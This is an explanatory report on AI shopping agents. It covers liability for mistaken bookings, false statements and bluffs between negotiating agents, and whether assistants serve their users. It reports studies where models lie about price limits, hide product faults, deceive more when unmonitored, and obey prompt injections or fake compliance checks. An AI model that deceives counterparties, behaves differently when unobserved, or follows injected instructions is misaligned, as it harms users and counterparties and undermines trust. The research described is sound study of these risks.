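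There are few, if any, reported rulings on mistaken purchases by AI assistants. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the user as the one visiting the site through her agent. That is consistent with the view that an assistant is its user's tool, but the court was applying computer-hacking law, and the case didn't involve a mistaken purchase.

### Who pays when the assistant buys the wrong thing

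Suppose the guest asked for three nights in March and her assistant booked three in May. The hotel did nothing wrong and will not give a refund. She can turn to her bank, but the rules on card payments mostly deal with other problems.

*The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that card systems assume whoever presents a card is its owner or someone the owner gave it to. US law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use is unauthorized if someone else pays without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. A guest who gave her assistant the card and told it to book a hotel will find it hard to show that the payment was unauthorized. If the law treats software as only a tool, she may even have made the payment herself.

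Debit cards have a stricter rule. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone her card is responsible for everything that person spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Regulators wrote the rule about people, but if banks applied it to software, a user whose assistant spent $900 instead of $600 would bear the loss. She would have a stronger argument if the bank had received a mandate with a $600 limit and approved $900 anyway.

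Under the European Union's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, although the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft, and more if she was grossly negligent. If she and her bank had agreed to use mandates, a $900 payment under a $600 mandate would appear to fall outside her consent. The May booking would appear to be within it, unless the mandate also limited the dates of the stay.

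EU shoppers can return most online purchases, such as an unwanted pair of shoes, within 14 days without giving a reason. This right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates.

A user can also start a *chargeback*, in which her bank asks the merchant's bank to reverse a payment under the card network's rules. This works well if the hotel had no room for her, but poorly if it provided exactly what the assistant ordered. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for purchases by agents, and that the files banks exchange have no field for the contents of a mandate. A bank would have to fit the May booking into a category designed for fraud or undelivered goods.

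Companies may also delete order confirmations before customers need them for a dispute. ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution* puts the usual window for disputes at about 120 days from the transaction, but for services that are never provided, the networks generally count from the date the customer expected them. Visa's rules for agent purchases require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, according to TinyFish. If that period starts at the purchase, the confirmation for a July stay booked in January could be gone before the guest learns she has no room.

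### AP2's table of disputes

AP2's first version, 0.1, included a table meant to outline how liability could be allocated. It lists what might go wrong and the main evidence for each case, but has no column for who pays. AP2 describes the table as a guide, since each payment network sets its own liability rules. For the hotel booking, most of it would look like this, with a last column for what the evidence would not settle:

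| Problem | Main evidence in version 0.1 | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The guest approves a booking and later calls it fraud | Her signed mandate | Whether she was the one who signed |
| The assistant picks the wrong room and she approves it | The signed cart, which shows that room | Whether the assistant misled her |
| The assistant books something outside her signed limits | The limits and the booking | Whether the guest, the hotel or the assistant's maker pays |
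| The hotel takes the money but provides no room | The mandate and payment, with no proof of a stay | Little, unless the hotel says she never arrived |
| A fraudster takes over her account | Records of the login and signing | Whether she was careless |

The third row is the hardest because the mismatch proves that somebody failed but not who. The assistant made the purchase, and the hotel or a payment company may have skipped a check. Version 0.1 is meant to place responsibility on a user, merchant or card issuer in most cases, and on an AI agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. An AI agent has no money, so in practice the company behind it would have to be responsible.

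Version 0.2 of AP2 is more exact about evidence but leaves more of the dispute to others. It requires whoever examines a dispute to recompute the hash of the checkout file and confirm that each receipt matches its mandate. It explicitly excludes how to resolve the dispute, how long to keep the records and how to retrieve them. This is reasonable because a technical standard can't override payment law, but a guest with perfect records may still have no rule that gets her money back.

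Massar, in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, criticizes AP2 for giving users no way to start a return or dispute without an agent. A user can still call the hotel or her bank, but both may be unable to find the signed records without help from the company whose assistant made the mistake.

### Whether the assistant's maker should pay

That company will usually have disclaimed responsibility. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use their terms of service to limit liability for purchases from other merchants. To challenge those terms, she would have to sue over a $555 booking. A court might refuse to enforce terms that put every loss on the user, for instance because they are *unconscionable*, or grossly unfair.

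One argument for making providers pay more is that they, unlike guests, can inspect the model, test it on a thousand bookings and correct its tendency to confuse dates. They also see the same mistake across many customers. Liability would give them a reason to fix errors that currently cost them little.

Providers can spread losses too. If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $200, covering every loss would cost 20 cents a booking. Most users would probably rather pay that than face a small chance of losing $200. The tool view was easier to defend when the person using a program had also set its rules.

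Defenders of the present rules can reply that users control some things the provider does not. A guest who asks for "somewhere nice in the spring" leaves the assistant to guess, and if the provider paid for every booking she disliked, she would have less reason to give clear instructions or check the booking. Some users would claim to have asked for March when they had asked for May. The 20-cent cost of cover also depends on a low error rate, and assistants often failed in Visa's shopping tests. Not every failure was a costly purchase, but if one booking in 20 went wrong, the same cover would cost $10.

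Heavy liability might lead providers to ask for approval at every step or refuse to buy anything expensive, and small companies might leave the market. Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that people already get too little help from tools that shop for them, because businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against such tools. Heavy liability could add to the shortage.

The EU's revised product-liability directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a hotel booked for the wrong month, so it will not settle disputes over such mistakes.

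A narrower rule would make the provider pay when its assistant breaks a limit that the user clearly set, and leave the user to pay for mistakes caused by vague instructions. This makes the provider responsible for something it can prevent, and the signed mandate makes many of these cases easy to prove. The provider would be liable for the assistant that paid $900 against a $600 limit, and for the May booking if the guest's request for March was on record. But a guest who wanted a quiet room and got one above the bar would have a claim only if the assistant had recorded her request, and AP2's standard limits don't include a place for such a request.

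## False statements, bluffs and manipulation between agents

A contract can be binding in form even when one side lied to get it. Suppose the hotel has 40 empty rooms, but its merchant agent writes that only one is left, and the guest's assistant stops bargaining and pays $600. Every signature is valid and the price is within the guest's limit, but the agent's claim is a *misrepresentation*, a false or misleading statement of fact that leads the other side to agree.

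### What does not count as misrepresentation

Negotiators omit a lot, and most of these omissions are legitimate. The hotel's agent doesn't have to mention that it would accept $495. An omission becomes misleading when it turns a true statement into a half-truth. If the assistant asks about noise and the agent replies that the room faces a peaceful courtyard, it must also mention the bar that opens there at ten.

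Sales talk is praise too vague for anyone to check, such as "the best hotel in town". "The tourist board's top-rated hotel" is a factual claim that can be checked against the board's ratings.

Negotiators usually use *bluff* to mean a false statement about one's own reservation price. An assistant bluffs if it writes "my user will not go above $500" when its user has approved $600.

A language model can also invent a fact without any plan to deceive, because it produces plausible text even where it lacks information. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine in its office. The agent made up details about the business and announced that it would appear in person the next day in a blazer and a red tie. An invented fact can mislead a customer as badly as a planned lie, for example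 when a guest books a hotel because its agent made up free parking.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into these categories. A hidden instruction for visiting agents to reveal their budgets contains no claim, so it can't be false. A lie gives the model a bad reason to agree, while an injected instruction works only if the model obeys it.

### Where the law draws the line

Trentacosta and Ryntz write in *Problems in Formation*, a chapter for practicing lawyers, that a party seeking to escape a contract because of a misrepresentation must show that a fact was misrepresented, that the fact was material or the statement was fraudulent, and that the party relied on it. A fact is *material* if it would likely affect a reasonable person's decision.

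Under the Restatement, a false statement about a material fact can undo a contract even if the speaker believed it. If a hotel's agent invents free parking, the hotel therefore can't defend the claim by pointing out that nobody meant to deceive the guest. Fraud is harder to prove. The jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Misrepresentation* requires clear and convincing evidence that the deceived party reasonably relied on a false statement of material fact. Opinions and statements of value don't qualify, so a hotel's agent could call a $555 stay "worth $700" without much risk.

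Lawyers negotiate for other people, as assistants do, and they have a written rule on lying. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adapted, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. A comment narrows the rule. In the version in Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), negotiators by convention do not ordinarily treat three kinds of statement as material fact: estimates of price or value, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, and the existence of an undisclosed principal, unless hiding the principal would be fraud. The convention covers both the bluff about $500 and an assistant that asks for a rate without revealing that it represents anyone.

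In 2006, the association's ethics committee said that a lawyer may say a client does not wish to settle for more than $50 even though its board has authorized more, but may not say that the board formally rejected any higher figure. It also said that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20. By the same reasoning, an assistant could write "my user doesn't want to pay more than $500", but not "my user's signed mandate limits me to $500" if the mandate allows $600.

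Lawyers disagree about how far this permission goes. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" and argues that a client's actual bottom line is material, so the other side should be able to rely on what a lawyer says about it. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) takes the committee to mean that statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise are not statements of material fact. The second reading fits the $50 example better. Verdict's *Lawyers Lying in Negotiations* complains that the association "tucks away" in a comment its permission for some lies. The version published by North Dakota Courts (2006) has neither the word "material" nor the comment on negotiating conventions.

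Rule 4.1 binds lawyers, not hotels, guests or software. It also covers only what the speaker knows to be false, so a word-for-word copy for AI agents would leave out most invented facts. For the statements in the hotel negotiation, the law would probably come out like this:

| Statement | The truth | Kind | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only one room left" | The hotel has 40 empty rooms | Misrepresentation | The guest may be able to undo the deal |
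| "Another guest has offered $200" a night | Nobody has | Misrepresentation | The same |
| "My user will not go above $500" | She has approved $600 | Bluff | Lawyers' convention tolerates it |
| "The best hotel in town" | Reviewers rank it ninth | Sales talk | No remedy |

The claim about another guest is dangerous because $200 a night for three nights comes to exactly $600, the guest's full limit, and an assistant that believed the claim might pay that much to keep the room. The guest would also have trouble proving the lie, since only the hotel knows who else made an offer.

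### How often models mislead when they bargain

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models negotiate cases adapted from business-school courses, including a job offer, a license and the price of a service. GPT-5, one of the 13, was also the grader. It read each side's private instructions and counted statements that contradicted them. Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false statements per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok 4 about 11.

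The rates were often much higher when price was the only issue, as it is when agents haggle over a hotel room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 per 100 messages in the cases with several issues to 50 in the price negotiation, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high went from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a single number leaves the parties little to argue with except claims nobody can check, such as their costs or other quotes.

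These totals combine statements that lawyers would treat differently. The grader counted an invented order from the boss as a lie, but it also counted a false claim about one's own budget, a kind of bluff that the comment to Rule 4.1 tolerates. The rates therefore overstate misrepresentation. They are also somewhat uncertain because eight AI graders agreed only modestly on what was a lie, though GPT-5's counts correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.755).

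Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly better deals. When different models faced each other, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between a model's lying and its opponent's was associated with a 1.9 percentage point larger share of the gains. That would be about $2 of the $105 being divided in the hotel negotiation. The association does not show that lying caused the better deals.

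In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested newer models specifically on bluffing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played buyer and seller in 320 negotiations over ten cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price met the seller's. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's reservation price, while the other side knew only a range.

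A grader scored how honest the informed side was about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding the figure, and 4 meant full openness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a kilogram of rice called $1.95 a fair price. A hotel's agent could similarly write "only one room left at this rate" when it has 40 at other rates.

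Contrary to economic theory, the side that knew its opponent's limit did worse. The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gains on average, apparently because it opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved toward it. This result offers little reassurance to a guest whose assistant has revealed her $600 limit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together favored sellers and reduced the total gains from trade.

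Other experiments have found misleading statements about the goods themselves. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of used-car sales between AI agents, a monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. One negotiation could contain several events, so these figures are not the percentage of negotiations that involved deception. Every seller model hid a known transmission fault when the fault threatened its goal, which is much more serious than bluffing about a price. Sellers also got higher prices when nobody was monitoring them.

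Agents that are told they may deceive seem to deceive more without being more successful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents bidding for work, most agents deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission raised GPT-5's density of deceptive claims from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not raise the agents' win rates.

*DecepEval* (October 2026) tests nine frontier models on a wider range of professional work. Its 1,532 test cases come in pairs, one neutral and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict of interest. These additions increased deception in all three task families, even among models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. An assistant told to get the lowest possible price already has such an incentive, so a low rate of deception in ordinary conversation is weak evidence that it will bargain honestly.

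### Whether assistants should be allowed to bluff

One argument for letting assistants bluff about a client's limit, as lawyers conventionally may, is that a bluff misleads nobody who expects it. If a guest would pay up to $600 for her stay and her assistant says "$500 is her limit," the hotel manager knows that it may not be. The guest could also say this herself, and it would be odd if she lost that freedom by asking software to bargain for her. The hotel would have an advantage if its agent could falsely claim that it can't go below $185 a night while her assistant had to be truthful about the $600.

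A ban on false statements about price limits would also be hard to enforce, because people often don't have an exact limit until they have to decide on an offer. A guest who told her assistant on Monday that her limit was $500 may approve $600 on Friday, and nobody could tell whether Monday's figure was false.

The main argument against bluffing is that an assistant doesn't need to do it. It can offer $500 and decline to discuss its user's limit. It would have to decline every time, though, because if it declined only when the limit was well above its offer, declining would reveal that the limit was higher.

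Bluffs can also destroy good deals. Suppose the guest's assistant could settle at $555, $45 below her limit. If it instead claims a limit of $500 and refuses to go higher, she gains $100 if the hotel accepts and nothing if it doesn't. The bluff gains her more on average if the hotel accepts more than 45% of the time. At 50%, she gains an average of $5 more, but half of the bookings fall through. Banning bluffs would not save every deal. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues note, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's limit, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade.

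The lawyers' convention on bluffing also assumes that both sides know it. Lawyers do, but a guest who negotiates directly with the hotel's agent may take "I can't go below $185" literally. US consumer law bars deceptive business practices even when the business didn't intend to deceive, so the convention could be a weak defense for a hotel that makes the same bluff a thousand times a day.

Finally, a model that bluffs may also make false statements of fact. A lawyer can learn the difference between a client's wishes and a board resolution, and can lose a license for ignoring it. Rewarding a model for profitable deals does not teach it this difference unless the reward also penalizes false statements of fact. The training result from Miceli-Barone and colleagues makes this a practical worry, although they measured honesty about reservation prices rather than about facts such as vacancies.

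For a consumer's assistant, staying silent about the user's price limit seems a better default than misstating it. Silence gives up little bargaining power and keeps the assistant's other statements believable. If hotels learned that an assistant never misstated its user's limit, the assistant could save some deals by truthfully saying that its user would pay no more than $500. The argument is weaker when both sides are businesses that expect bluffing.

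### What the protocols can catch

Because the trust protocols check only signatures and authority, they catch some lies completely and have no effect on others:

| False statement | Can the protocols catch it? |
|---|---|
| The hotel changes the price after the guest approves it | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
| A fraudster poses as a well-known hotel | Yes, if the assistant checks that the key belongs to that hotel |
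| Someone forges an instruction from the hotel's owner | Only if the agent requires the owner's signature |
| The hotel claims to have one room left | No, because the hotel keeps the records |
| The hotel invents a rival guest | No |
| The hotel promises a quiet room above the bar | No |
| An Agent Card lists a refund skill that doesn't work | No, the assistant finds out by using it |

Anthropic later moved the vending-machine experiment to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent. They twice got it to cut all its prices to zero, once by showing it fabricated notes of a board meeting and once by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots". PYMNTS reports that it ended more than $1,000 in the red. A rule that only signed instructions count would have exposed the fabricated notes, but no signature check can stop an agent from accepting a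 bad argument.

Signatures can also help an honest party prove a true claim. If a rival hotel has signed a checkout for $540, the assistant can show it to the first hotel, which then has less reason to believe unsigned claims about rival offers. But showing the checkout reveals one hotel's price to another. Signatures are less useful to a hotel that wants to prove it has another bidder, because an accomplice posing as a guest could sign a $200 bid with no intention of paying, much as some traders place orders they plan to cancel.

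A signed spending limit shows how much a user has authorized her assistant to spend, but it doesn't prove that she would refuse to pay more. A hotel guest could sign a $500 mandate, have her assistant show it to the hotel, and sign another for $600 if the hotel refused.

Some systems for trade between agents add a judge of quality. Mao and colleagues describe Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the payment and the work in escrow while an *evaluator agent* decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. This could catch false claims about a translation or a data file before the seller gets paid. But a seller may try to deceive the evaluator, and the evaluator can't check some claims firsthand, such as whether a hotel room above a bar is quiet at night.

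### A market where sellers can lie about quality

Another way to deal with lies that signatures miss is to penalize them. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market with ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They ran the simulation five times, for ten rounds each. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

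A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, for a profit of $4. A poor one cost $2 to make and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller advertised it as good. Lying therefore raised the seller's profit on a poor product from $1 to $6. A buyer who paid $8 for a poor product worth $4 lost $4.

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller whose lie was challenged lost $2 instead of making $6. If the chance of a challenge is p, lying under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty pays better once p is above 25%.

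| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False claims fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides earned more. Lei and colleagues report the same pattern in an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers.

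The conclusion that agents "autonomously" exploit weak reputation systems is less convincing. The instructions made profit the sellers' only goal and explicitly let them advertise any quality regardless of what they made, which is close to permission to lie. Buyers also had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales. A perfectly selfish seller in that market would have lied every time, but these sellers lied far less often. In interviews before they acted, every seller did plan to exploit the final rounds, when ratings would no longer matter, but stated plans are weaker evidence than actual sales.

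Warrants also had mixed results when sellers were under financial stress. In further runs, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and used those messages to introduce the stress. With warrants, the average number of false sales was zero when the platform raised its fees and 1.0 when sellers were in debt. In a price war, it was 8.0, hardly better than the 9.8 with ratings alone.

A hotel could use the same kind of deposit to back claims that a guest can easily check on arrival, such as a courtyard view or a working pool. The deposit would be less useful for a claim like "only one room left", because the guest would never see that 40 other rooms were available.

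### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a larger simulation to see how AI assistants cope with competing sellers, some of them manipulative. The assistants shopped for imaginary customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a home repair. They could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers used two markets, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the researchers then subtracted the price from what the purchase was worth to the customer.

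In one test of manipulation, a business received one of six descriptions. One was honest. Three were ordinary misrepresentations that claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers, or spread fear about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, one mild and one forceful, that instructed visiting agents to choose that business. The forceful one also made false accusations against rivals.

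Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the manipulation attempts almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well, though Gemini had some trouble with the forceful instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. They often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used injected instructions, and the two open models also sent it extra payments in response to false awards and customer reviews.

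That is encouraging for anyone using a strong model, and the models tested are now more than a year old. But the researchers wrote the five manipulative descriptions in advance. A real attacker could keep trying new wording and would need only one version that worked against a popular assistant.

Every model, including the stronger ones, also strongly preferred the first offer to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. This preference does not harm users if all the offers are equally good, but it gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

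When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Assistants tend to take the first offer, which makes false claims of scarcity, such as "only one room left", more effective. The best protection is a second offer, because an assistant that has one loses little by ignoring the claim, even if it is true.

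## Whether an assistant serves its own user

A second offer protects the guest only if her assistant looks for one, and she can't tell from the hotel's signatures whether it did. An assistant is *loyal* if it pursues its own user's interests rather than those of its maker, a platform or the counterparty. In the hotel booking, a price of $555 gives the guest $45 of the $105 at stake. If the hotel learns that her limit is $600 and insists on that price, she gains none of the $105, although she still gets a room at a price she approved.

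She could lose that $45 because her assistant misjudges what she wants, bargains badly, reveals her limit, or favors a company that pays the assistant's maker. People usually call favoring a paying company disloyal and bargaining badly incompetent, but the receipt looks the same either way. A guest who wonders whether her assistant serves her therefore has to consider all four possibilities.

### Knowing what the user wants

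In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then listed the goods, haggled and closed deals in Slack, an office messaging system, without consulting anyone. Afterward, the employees met and exchanged the goods. One of them received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste well but didn't know he had that snowboard.

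A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), measured how much an agent learns from such a conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. For any two books, an agent and its user agreed on which was better 61% of the time.

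Ten books form 45 pairs, so an average agent put about 27 pairs in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and people do find it hard to describe their taste in books. Still, an assistant that gets nearly two in five comparisons wrong should not make many unsupervised choices about taste. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users, so better haggling would not have helped much.

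A hotel guest can state her dates and price exactly, but she may not think to mention that she sleeps badly. An assistant that had read her email for a year might have that information, but it would also have more private information that it could reveal.

### Bargaining competently

Project Deal consisted of four markets that ran at the same time with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. The employees didn't know about this difference. They exchanged goods based on one all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, so the comparison between models depends on deals that nobody carried out.

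| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |

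The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth 12% or 13% of the price to a buyer or a seller. In one of the larger gaps, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the averages may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

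Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one employee asked for the manner of a cowboy down on his luck and got it. For Project Swap, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

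People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

The last comparison could easily have missed a real but modest preference for Opus, because at least 20 of the 28 respondents would have had to prefer it for the difference to be statistically significant. The finding is still plausible, because a user never sees the deal a better agent would have made.

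The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from one company, trading cheap used goods with colleagues. One told his agent that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". A hotel chain bargaining with a guest has no such concern, and it can spend far more on its model than the guest can. The gap between strong and weak agents might therefore matter more in real commerce, though we can't tell from Project Deal how much more.

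If better assistants cost more, wealthier people could pay lower prices. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names greater inequality as a risk of an economy of AI agents and discusses auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. An auction leaves less room for haggling, although a weak agent can still bid badly.

### Keeping the user's secrets

A skillful assistant can still lose its user's gains with one sentence that reveals the worst terms she would accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Dylan Liu, 2026) measures how often this happens using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over refunds, medical bills, deposits, private sales and similar matters.

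The simulated user wants as much money as possible and gives the agent two figures. The agent may accept any offer above the higher figure, must ask her about offers between the two, and must never accept less than the lower one, which is her limit. The agent also needs her approval before sharing some documents. The counterparty follows a fixed script. It gradually raises its offer, but if the agent reveals the limit, it offers exactly that amount and won't change it. To succeed, the agent must reach an acceptable deal if one exists and walk away if none does. It must also respect the limit, get any approval it needs and keep the user's secrets.

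A simple program with no language model succeeded in 92% of the 1,435 test negotiations, so the task was feasible. Seventeen language models had success rates from 6% to 75%, and 48% of all their deals broke at least one rule. Depending on the model, they revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and acted without a required approval in 2% to 23%.

Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model, negotiated for a client after an internet company offered her a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but added that she would take legal or official steps if they could not agree on at least $145, and she got exactly $145. Another model gave a passport number and home address to a counterparty whose message contained a fake automated compliance check.

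All but one of the models revealed the spending limit more often than they exceeded it. A signed limit of $600 can block a larger charge, but it cannot stop a model from revealing the limit in a message.

When the simple program added one sentence stating the limit, its user's average gain fell from 70% of the best achievable to zero. Liu wrote the counterparty's script to have this effect, so the figure describes a worst case. Real merchant agents may exploit a known limit less fully. In the grocery negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, the side that knew its opponent's limit did worse. Liu also tested only downloadable models with at most 120 billion parameters, and he turned off or reduced step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. Leading commercial models might keep secrets much better.

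Liu tried three fixes on one of the smaller models. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Ordinary code that blocked unapproved deals removed nearly all of them, but it didn't inspect messages, so the model kept leaking secrets. A set of protective instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches but also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 59% to 26%.

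### How much the two sides should know

Secrecy can also prevent a deal that would suit both sides, since the hotel's agent may give up if it wrongly concludes that the guest can't pay $495. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave agents different amounts of information about each other in three kinds of market. They tested ten models, including several of the most capable from 2026, and told every agent to maximize its own gain.

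Their bargaining game is similar to the hotel booking. A seller with cost c and a buyer with value v exchange price offers, and the total gain from a deal is v − c whatever the price. A deal at price p scores 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)². The score is 1 if the two sides gain equally, and 0 if one side gets the whole gain or they fail to agree. The $555 booking scores 0.98 and a $600 booking scores 0.

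The agents were told either both sides' exact price limits or only whether a profitable price existed. In negotiations of up to six messages, giving them the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. With the limits, Grok's agents reached a deal every time, up from 80%, but the side that went first took most of the gain.

Going first mattered even more when there was time for only one offer. GPT-5.1 sellers who knew both limits took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one. The hotel would charge about $597 in the first case and about $495 in the second.

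Agents could also miss part of the total gain available from a trade. When they swapped two kinds of goods, some had the other side's exact values for the goods and others had only its preference between them. Having the exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's combined gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Several models used this information to demand terms that helped them less than they hurt the other side. With ten kinds of goods, beneficial swaps were harder to find, and having the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

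Full disclosure did the most damage in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Sellers asked for more, buyers offered less with nearly every model, and profitable trades fell through. With Claude Opus 5.5, combined gains were 64.1% of the maximum under full disclosure, down from 94.6% when the agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked.

Full openness is therefore a risky default for the guest's assistant. Seven of the ten models reached better-balanced deals in the six-message bargaining game when given both limits, but her assistant can't choose which model the hotel uses. A safer option would be a trusted service that told both agents their limits overlapped without revealing either figure. Both agents would then have reason to pursue a deal, but the hotel would not know to ask for $600.

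### Who pays the assistant

An assistant may know what its user wants, bargain well and keep her information private, yet still book a hotel that suits her less because its maker earns more from that booking. The transaction fees that Meta hopes to earn from Muse are one incentive of this kind.

Suppose hotels pay the assistant's maker a 10% commission. Bargaining the price down from $600 to $555 saves the guest $45 and costs the maker $4.50, which is a fairly weak reason to haggle less. The choice between hotels is a bigger concern. If a rival offers an equally good room for $540 but pays only 2%, booking the first hotel costs the guest $15 more and earns the maker $44.70 more ($55.50 instead of $10.80). Charging every hotel the same rate would nearly remove this temptation among those that pay, but hotels that refused to pay would still be at a disadvantage.

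Paid placement lets a hotel buy a better position in the list of options, and it can work without information about the payment being given to the assistant's model. Assistants in the Magentic Marketplace experiments strongly preferred the first offer to arrive, so a platform could steer bookings by selling hotels an earlier place in the queue. Companies that auction advertising already face a similar conflict between favoring the highest bidder and showing the result that best suits the user.

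A seller may also own the assistant. Amazon makes the Alexa assistant and blocks outside agents from its store. Whatever Amazon's reasons, this policy makes it harder for customers to use an assistant whose owner has no stake in where they shop. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) warned in *AI loyalty* that a virtual assistant might encourage purchases from a particular vendor, or allow only those purchases, without telling the user.

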